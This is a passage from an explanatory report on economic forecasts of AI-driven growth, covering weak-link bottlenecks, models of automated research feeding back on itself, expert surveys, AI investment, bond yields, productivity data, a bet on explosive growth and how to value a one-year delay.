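He also doubts that numbers from the past 40 years or more still apply. AI may help scientists combine earlier discoveries and choose better experiments. In the model, that would change two parameters: how productive research spending is and how much harder new ideas become to find. Small changes in these parameters could have large effects in the very long run. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback between ideas and output in one number. If it is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. In the March draft's slow scenario, it is 0.95. Changing the parameter for the difficulty of new ideas from −2 to −1.8 would raise it above 1. The explosion would still take a very long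 time, because the feedback would be barely strong enough.

Coey would also replace the assumption that labor grows only as fast as the human population by adding "digital workers", a stock of AI labor that grows with investment in AI. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do. Digital workers would make the supply of replacements grow faster, and would matter most if they could do many of the remaining human tasks at once.

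His most damaging point may be that Jones and Tonetti assign each task entirely to people or to machines, which leaves out work they do together. If AI helps nurses and electricians do their jobs better, human productivity on the weak links could grow faster than the 0.5 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti chose by "introspection". That figure sets the long-run growth rate whenever some work always needs people.

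Coey did not build the alternative model, and he concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. His objections therefore show where the forecast might be too low, but not by how much.

### McCluskey: robots that can do any job

Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, expects world growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. He attributes nearly all of the difference to the question of how soon robots will be able to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person, which he expects around 2030.

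McCluskey's objection is about the pace of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's history, machines take over roughly 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, with a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. McCluskey attributes this pattern to machines that each did one thing. He argues that about ten years ago AI systems began to carry what they learn from one task to another, and that the paper's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. As evidence he cites METR, a group that tests AI models, which has found that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly. He claims that the same trend will extend to physical work.

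The March draft gives examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades: calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth when machines can do everything, so it would be consistent with his view if he were right about that date. But he has not run the model with his own inputs, so his 30 percent remains an estimate.

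The evidence on current robots only partly supports him. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Nursing and general repair, which resemble two of the examples in the March draft, are among the jobs where robots can do little even under highly controlled conditions.

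McCluskey expects robot prices to break from their past trend, so a forecast based on that trend cannot refute him. He believes that software is no longer the main obstacle and that the remaining problems are fairly ordinary hardware engineering. For his date to hold, though, robots would have to become far cheaper and more capable within about four years, and factories would then have to build them in huge numbers. The strongest evidence against his date is that robots can do some work only at uncompetitive prices.

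The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that even complete automation of tasks would remove the human bottleneck. He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task, leaving them the work in between, which is essential but hard to define. He points to software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code. By his account, they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. This is an early observation from one industry, and companies may still be learning how to reorganize. But AI is strongest in this industry, so the example counts against the assumption that output will rise in step with automation.

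McCluskey also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labor. He says some areas, such as dementia care and sports, might stay human, but growth doesn't depend on them. This holds for a company that wants to build more factories, but less so for GDP, which counts care and schooling whether or not factories need them. If everything else becomes cheap, households may spend a larger share of their income on these services, and the services' slow growth would then reduce GDP growth more.

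The elasticity would still matter in factories. McCluskey expects weak links after 2030, mostly limits on energy, and a low elasticity would make a shortage of electricity as damaging as a shortage of nurses. But robots can relieve a shortage of electricity by building power plants, which they can't do for a shortage of people. If machines can produce all the remaining weak links, those links could slow growth for years without holding it near 2 percent.

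## Whether AI can speed up research enough to raise growth

Weak links limit what an economy gains from cheaper office work, but AI could also raise growth by speeding up research. A delay would postpone a one-time rise in the level of output if AI adds to the stock of knowledge only once, or a rise in the growth rate if better AI keeps making research faster.

### Why more research effort gives a one-time gain

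Most of the economists working on this question start from the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, new ideas come from research effort, and ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Korinek and colleagues use this version for the United States:

growth rate of ideas = ν × R / A^2.86

R is research effort (measured as spending), A is the stock of ideas, and ν is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent, 2.86, comes from historical evidence on how quickly research has become less productive. Because A is in the denominator, growth slows as knowledge accumulates unless spending keeps rising. Without AI, the stock of ideas grows 1.67 percent a year, and research spending has to grow about 4.8 percent a year (1.67 × 2.86) to maintain that rate.

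Suppose AI doubled research effort overnight, and effort then stayed at twice its old path. The equation gives the following results.

| Years after the doubling | Growth of ideas per year | Stock of ideas above its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 12% |
| 30 | 1.9% | 22% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 25% |
| Long run | 1.7% | 27% |

In this model, growth doubles at first and then falls back to its old rate, leaving the level 27 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Output per worker eventually rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, so a 12 percent gain after ten years would exceed most forecasts of a one-time gain from AI. An economy that started a year late would stay behind for decades.

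### When better AI supplies the effort

The example assumes a single increase in effort. But if AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement increases the effort available for the next one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain why this feedback may still be too weak to speed progress up. They define r as the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is 1, doubling the total effort makes AI twice as good, and each doubling of performance takes as long as the last. Doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

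For the economy as a whole, the equation above implies an r of about 0.35 (1/2.86), far too low for acceleration. It may be higher for AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and estimate about 4 for chip technology. They expect a value above 1 for chip production, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Once AI has fully automated the work, they think there is about a 50 percent chance that the software feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures don't account for regulation and other human obstacles.

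They describe their note as rough, and their estimate for chip technology shows why. They start at 5, cut it to 3 because human thought is only part of what chip research needs, double it to 6 because better chips also allow better models, and reduce it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They then lower it again by an unstated amount because experts believe current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

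### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, 2026) builds such loops into a model of the whole economy. Each sector does its own research, and in the technological feedback loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for instance, can run more AI researchers, who then find better ways to train AI. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computing power. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Growth can be explosive in this sense while still well below 30 percent a year.

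*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four authors, restates the condition in plainer terms. Growth is explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Whether this happens depends on labor's share of income today, how quickly returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and what share of each sector's tasks AI has automated. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, explosive growth requires automating only 13 percent, and 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate.

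The last few points before the threshold matter so much because the loops compound. If each extra dollar of output leads to another 50 cents, which leads to another 25, and so on, the total is two dollars. If each round is 90 percent as large as the one before, the total is ten dollars, and at 100 percent it has no limit.

Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production, because returns to chip research have diminished much more slowly.

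In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, a date at which output becomes infinite. If output doubled in one year, for example, and each further doubling took 20 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Real output can't be infinite, so growth would have to slow before that date. The simulation suggests that growth could accelerate within a few years, but it can't show how high growth would go.

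The six-year date also depends on the simulation's assumption that software research is fully automated from the start. Davidson and colleagues write that just above the 13 percent threshold, output may take many decades to become infinite.

Both the threshold and the date depend on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which rules out weak links. With a lower elasticity, growth would slow as long as people still did some of the tasks. The four authors consider such bottlenecks important, but they also show that growth could still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to outpace the slowdown. Their model does not establish how fast AI will take over tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates suggest that machines have done so slowly.

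### How Korinek can be an author of both results

In the Anthropic Institute scenarios, which Korinek wrote with Charles Jones and others, AI's effect on research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030. This is true even in the extreme scenario, where GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI.

The effect is small because the model treats research spending as a share of GDP that AI does not change, so AI can raise research effort only as much as it raises GDP. In the extreme scenario, research effort is therefore 32 percent higher by 2030. If sustained indefinitely, this increase would raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but the gain takes decades to build up and reaches only 0.6 percent by 2030. In the more ordinary case of a 5 percent rise in GDP, TFP growth would rise from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent.

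The model also omits the feedback loop that drives the singularity. Its scenarios fix in advance how good AI becomes each year, so Korinek and colleagues describe any gains from AI improving itself as "hard-coded". They write that their model cannot produce the acceleration in Davidson and colleagues' paper.

The two papers therefore address different questions. The scenarios take a path of AI progress as given and estimate its effect on the economy over a few years. Davidson and colleagues ask whether AI progress and economic growth could each speed up the other, with no fixed end date. The small research effect in the scenarios is weak evidence against such feedback, because the model cannot represent it.

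Multiplying the share of work done with AI in 2030 by the fraction of that work AI does alone gives 2 percent of workers' tasks in the modest scenario, 9 percent in the substantial one and 27 percent in the extreme one. Only the extreme scenario passes the 13 percent threshold. This comparison is rough, because AI does no physical work in these scenarios and the threshold assumes equal automation in every sector.

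### How bottlenecks differ between research fields

A single figure for research effort leaves out large differences between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much AI would speed up research in one field, such as cancer drugs or software. In his model, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the work.

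If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, his result for a fixed budget simplifies to:

speed of progress = 1 / (γ/√C + 1 − γ)²

γ is the share of tasks AI does, and C is how many times cheaper AI does them than people would. A speed of 1 is the pace of a field where people do everything.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI 10 times cheaper | AI 1,000 times cheaper | AI free and unlimited |
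|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2.3 times | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 6.8 times | 61 times | 100 times |

When AI does a fifth of the tasks, making it a hundred times cheaper barely speeds up the field. Extending AI to more tasks speeds it up far more. Stronger bottlenecks lower every figure in the table. For example, with an elasticity of 0.2, free AI on half of the tasks makes research only 2.4 times as fast, instead of 4 times.

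Jones also derives a rule for small improvements in machines. If machines account for 10 percent of a field's research budget, making them 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by about 0.1 percent. As machines improve, their share of the budget shrinks, and so does the benefit of the next improvement.

Cancer research may still require slow testing even after AI takes over the thinking. A team has to find a mutation that drives the cancer, work out the structure of the protein involved, find a compound that blocks it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. AI can already help with protein structures and may suggest better compounds, but patients still need time to respond to a treatment. Software research has fewer slow steps like this, so speeding it up would not mean equally fast progress in medicine, farming or construction.

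### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The feedback from better AI to faster research should appear first in AI research itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times at 15 percent. They call this a rough calculation and find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

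The most direct evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

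This is good evidence that the feedback exists, but the size of the effect is uncertain. METR estimates from benchmark scores that the pace is 1.9 times what it was earlier, and other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

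AI could double the pace of research and still be too weak to keep that pace rising unless companies also added staff and chips. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also cautions that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not hold for more complex work. METR studied a company where people still work alongside AI, whereas the six-year simulation assumes that AI does all software research.

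### Whether computing power will hold the feedback back

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it isn't enough for AI to do more kinds of research. In the usual model, many weak researchers can replace a strong one, so enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed.

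For the feedback to sustain itself, AI then has to keep taking over more tasks, or the remaining human work will limit progress. It also has to keep getting more research done with the same computing power. Otherwise, taking over more tasks just leaves less computing power for each one.

For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return that, much like r, has to exceed 1. To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the research work that still needed people. Tadepalli holds chips fixed and so counts only the 46 percent of the growth in task length that comes from better software. The return is 3.45 for the speed at which AI takes over tasks, but only 1.07 for efficiency.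 Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations that vary the inputs across the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development.

Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of cases. Self-sustaining acceleration never occurs in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurs in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The growth rate of task lengths explains almost none of the variation. Faster growth in task lengths would therefore strengthen the condition that AI already seems likely to meet, but the other condition would remain in doubt.

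The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computing power and the supply of training data as possible constraints on software progress. Both could slow the feedback even if Tadepalli's two conditions held.

AI could also improve rapidly without raising economic growth much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding more efficient training methods, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. A lab can tell within hours whether a new training method works, so AI may improve at such tasks much faster than at running a hospital or managing a building site. A delay would reduce output only slightly if AI's rapid improvement were limited to narrow tasks, but far more if AI also sped up research and production in the rest of the economy.

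## What surveys, markets and economic data show so far

No economy has yet had AI that does most of its work, so the evidence for and against the growth forecasts is indirect. It consists of forecasters' stated expectations, investors' spending, and official statistics for the first four years after ChatGPT's release. On balance, this evidence favors a modest or moderate gain until about 2030, but it is much weaker for the decades after that.

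### Economists who expect strong AI and ordinary growth

The most detailed survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Unlike the American adults whom Korinek and colleagues surveyed, these respondents forecast GDP directly.

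Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do a task only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described only what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use it.

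On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, averaged over the five years leading up to 2030 and the five years leading up to 2050. It combines the industry and policy respondents as "AI experts".

| Group | 2030, overall forecast | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
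|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast is about half a percentage point higher than most official and private projections, so they expect AI to raise growth. But even the AI experts' median forecast for the rapid scenario is far below explosive growth.

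Low forecasts, such as Acemoglu's, usually assume weak AI, but the economists in this study had to suppose that AI would outperform people at most tasks by 2030. Their median growth forecast for 2050 was still only 3.5 percent. That would be fast for a rich country but not unprecedented. American growth last exceeded 3.5 percent over a full decade in 1992–2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

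Many economists expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, trade wars and an aging population. Some of the gain would go toward people working less. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, while output per hour grew 4 percent a year.

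Their forecast is consistent with weak links that strongly limit growth. Twenty years of 3.5 percent growth instead of 2 percent makes an economy about 34 percent larger. The weak-links formula gives almost the same gain, 35 percent, if half of the economy becomes free and the elasticity of substitution is 0.3. However, AI that also outperforms people at most physical tasks should eventually reach much more than half of the economy. The forecast therefore also depends on slow adoption, and 20 years is a long time for firms not to use machines that are as cheap and reliable as their workers.

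Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about the probability of each scenario accounted for 0.3 percent of the total, and disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16 percent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts Cunningham's conclusion from published forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Both findings may hold for the people they cover, since the published forecasts assume very different AI, while economists asked to imagine the same AI still disagree about its effects.

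The survey has some weaknesses as a forecast. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists the team had tried to recruit. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that displaying historical data prominently may have drawn forecasts toward past growth. The economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario, with a median 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in 2050.

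AI has also advanced since the survey closed. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey had, but made about the same economic forecasts. This fits the finding that these forecasters' views on growth depend only loosely on their views about AI.

### What technology companies' spending implies

Companies that spend heavily on AI presumably expect to profit from it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this assumption to estimate how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies forecast about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

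The calculation starts from 2022, before the boom. If equipment lasts four years and $155 billion a year just replaced what wore out, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. In the model, a company whose equipment becomes M times as productive wants M times as much of it. From 2024 to 2027 it has to build up the larger stock and replace whatever wears out:

total investment = $620 billion × (1.75 × M − 0.75)

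Actual and projected spending over those four years totals $2,452 billion, which gives M = 2.7. The AI sector was about 3 percent of the economy before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive raises GDP by about 5 percent by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter then add the possibility of further booms of the same size in 2029 and 2030.

| Further booms | Assumed probability | GDP gain from AI by 2030 | AI investment per year afterwards |
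|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | $3,192 billion |

Only the 5.4 percent gain comes from the spending data. The other two gains depend on an assumed 50 percent chance of a boom in each year, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. The 5.4 percent gain is several times Acemoglu's ten-year gain and lies between the modest and substantial scenarios of Korinek and colleagues.

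Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion is forecast spending, but the result is not very sensitive to the forecast. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026 spending, M would be 2.4 instead of 2.7.

More seriously, investors can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers wanted. Wachter and Wachter accept that AI spending could be a similar bubble. They also note that companies racing for the same market may each build as if they will win it, and together build too much. To check this, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. M then ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending, though shared overoptimism still could. The method measures what managers believe, and a company can also profit by taking business from others, which adds nothing to GDP.

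Wachter and Wachter's long-run forecast, growth of about 7 percent a year, has a weaker basis. They infer it from the stock market, where dividends are about 1 percent of share prices. If investors require a real return of 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow 7 percent a year, and Wachter and Wachter attribute this growth to future AI booms. But the 8 percent includes an assumed reward of 5 percentage points for the risk of owning shares. With a reward of 3 points, the implied growth falls to 5 percent. The dividend figure also leaves out the money companies return to investors by buying back shares.

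### What interest rates would do

Expectations of explosive growth should also affect interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. In the simplest models:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption per person

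Impatience is the return people want just for waiting, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they grow richer. If θ is 1, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the interest rate by eight percentage points.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that fear of extinction would also raise real interest rates, since people who doubt they will survive have little reason to save. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when they first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

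Rates have risen since then. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 3 percent above inflation, close to an 18-year high. Analysts mostly attributed this to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by then, twice as much as in all of 2025. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields also jumped after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the war with Iran. All of these could have raised rates even if investors did not expect faster growth. Professional forecasters have raised the real policy rate they expect from about 0.7 to 1 percent, but Haver Analytics reports that they still expect policy rates to fall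 back eventually.

A real yield of 3 percent suggests that investors do not confidently expect double-digit growth, but they could still think it has a serious chance. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance of becoming so rich that an extra dollar would be worthless to them. That lowers the price of a bond that pays out in 30 years by at most a tenth, which adds only about 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield. Even a 50 percent chance adds at most about 2.3 points. Bond yields are therefore weak evidence against a less than even chance of explosive growth, especially since tariffs, wars and deficits move them by similar amounts.

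Economists also dispute whether interest rates would rise much. In Wachter and Wachter's model, uncertainty about whether further booms will come makes safe bonds more attractive, and the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. In another model, from a paper summarized in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe rate falls to almost zero.

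The most direct test, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), found that US government bond yields fell around major AI model releases. Across 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025, average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

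In the simple model, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or an end to scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, such as AI enriching shareholders while people who rely on safe bonds expect to lose out, or AI improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. The study is good evidence that investors take AI seriously, but it also makes the level of interest rates much harder to use as a growth forecast.

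### Productivity and AI output today

American output per hour outside farming grew 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But quarterly figures are very noisy. The first estimate for the same quarter, a month earlier, was 3.6 percent, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported.

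US labor productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and close to its average of 2.2 percent since 1947. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, three years after this recovery began.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Use of AI is growing quickly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all, and only 18 percent of firms reported using it in late 2025.

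AI's effects are easier to see in investment and prices. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in US GDP over the year to the end of 2025. Building data centers raises GDP whether or not anyone gains from using them. Demand from data centers has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and software prices have also risen. Carollo and colleagues say these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation, but they still think large and lasting productivity gains are likely.

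GDP may miss some of what AI already produces. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat the AI sector as an imaginary island that buys electricity and labor from the rest of the economy and sells it AI services. The island's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8 percent of US GDP, and had grown by about 145 percent in a year. They estimate that its quality-adjusted GDP grew by about 2,600 percent.

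The difference comes from falling prices. The cost of an AI answer of a given quality falls about 94 percent a year, so a dollar buys roughly 16 times as much as a year earlier. Most AI output also goes to other businesses, so GDP includes it only through what those businesses sell. If all the quality gains had passed into final goods and services, they would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025.

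Korinek and McKelvey call these figures an upper bound, and the true effect is probably far smaller. They measure quality by scores on standard tests, and a model that answers test questions 16 times as cheaply doesn't make an accountant 16 times as productive. They don't claim that official GDP misses much today, but they worry that the error could grow once AI replaces workers instead of helping them, because the number of workers would no longer limit the gains.

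The small effects of AI in 2026 are consistent with its later effects staying modest or rising steeply. Based on the inputs Korinek and colleagues use, about 1.4 percent of American work involved AI in mid-2026, with a gain of roughly 35 to 57 percent on that work, which makes total output about half a percent higher. If this increase in output doubled every year, it would reach 2 percent by mid-2028 and 16 percent by mid-2031. If it grew by 0.15 percentage points a year, about its average pace since ChatGPT appeared, it would reach 0.8 percent by mid-2028 and 1.25 percent by mid-2031. Over the next two years, annual growth would differ by only about 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios, which ordinary swings in productivity could easily hide.

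The data are evidence against the earliest dates for explosive growth. In GATE's default run, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, which would require an enormous change within months. The data cannot be used to refute Acemoglu's forecast, because an extra 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to detect in these statistics.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

Moll has bet money on his view that growth will stay well below the explosive range. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms he and Andrew Ho agreed with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen in August 2026. Moll and Ho win if real US GDP per person never grows by 15 percent or more within a year before the end of 2033. They have staked $240,000 against the other side's $60,000.

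The terms compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. They also count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

At four-to-one odds, both sides break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen probably put the chance higher, because they would collect their winnings in a much richer world, where the money might matter less to them. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll but called both sides sincere.

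The bet is a good test of whether explosive growth will come soon, but not of much else. Moll would win even if American GDP per person grew 8 percent a year from 2030, though forecasts of a small one-time gain would then be badly wrong. He would also win if explosive growth began in 2040.

### What would tell the forecasts apart

Productivity growth is the most direct evidence, but it takes several years to separate a trend from noise. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect output per hour to grow 2.0 percent a year up to 2030, or 3.2 percent if AI progress is rapid. Three years above 3 percent would be strong evidence against the lowest forecasts, unless the economy was recovering from a recession. Three more years near 2 percent would make double-digit growth in the early 2030s much less likely, but would hardly affect a forecast like Erdil's, in which AI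 that can replace a remote worker arrives around 2045.

Revenue data could provide earlier evidence. If the AI sector that Korinek and McKelvey measured kept growing by 145 percent a year in dollars, it would reach about $3.7 trillion in 2028, more than a tenth of the American economy. Either that growth slows sharply before then or AI becomes one of the country's largest industries. Prices would also be informative, because once AI can do a whole job, its sellers can base their prices on a worker's wage instead of the price of last year's model, and the price of a given ability might stop falling.

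Investment should also diverge. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the five companies' annual spending after 2030 stays near $1.2 trillion if another boom arrives. If none does, it falls to $441 billion, below the $755 billion forecast for 2026. If spending collapsed earlier and companies wrote off data centers they could not fill, that would mean the spending had overstated AI's value from the start.

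The most useful comparison may be between AI use and productivity growth. The surveyed economists estimate that generative AI will assist 10 percent of American work hours in 2030, or 24 percent if progress is rapid, up from about 3 percent in 2024. If use reached 24 percent and productivity still grew only 2 percent a year, slow adoption could no longer explain the small gains, and weak links would be the more likely cause. If productivity instead rose in step with use, the small effects seen so far would look like the start of a much larger change.

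## From a growth forecast to the cost of one year's delay

Productivity and spending data don't yet show which growth forecast is right, but each forecast implies a cost of waiting. The calculations here assume that a one-year pause delays every future gain from AI by one year, though a real pause would probably delay only some of them. Any cost not attributed to someone is this report's own calculation from a published forecast.

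### The loss in one year and in all years

Output with AI is the no-AI path times a multiplier:

output with AI = N(t) × M(t)

N(t) is output in year t without further gains from AI. M(t) is 1 before the gains begin and 1.1 once AI has raised output by 10 percent. If the gains arrive D years late, the economy in year t has the multiplier it would otherwise have had D years earlier, so:

loss in year t = N(t) × [M(t) − M(t − D)]

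On a graph, the total loss is the area between the original path and the delayed one. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* uses the same measure to value changes in the whole course of human history.

For a one-time gain, the total is easy to find. Suppose AI raises output by 3 percent, one point a year for three years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if AI arrives on time | 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
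| Gain if AI arrives a year late | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Loss | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The losses add up to 3 percent of one year's GDP, the same as the gain itself. In general, for a one-time gain G and a delay of D years:

total loss = D × G × one year's GDP

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) explains that moving a path one year earlier means skipping a year at the starting level and gaining a year at the final level. A delay does the reverse, so the economy spends one more year at the starting level and one less at the final level. The years in between are the same but come a year later.

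The formula does not include the speed of adoption. Slow adoption spreads the same loss over more years. In the Penn Wharton forecast, for example, AI raises GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. A one-year delay would therefore cost 3.7 percent of a year's GDP in total, but more than half of the loss would fall after 2035.

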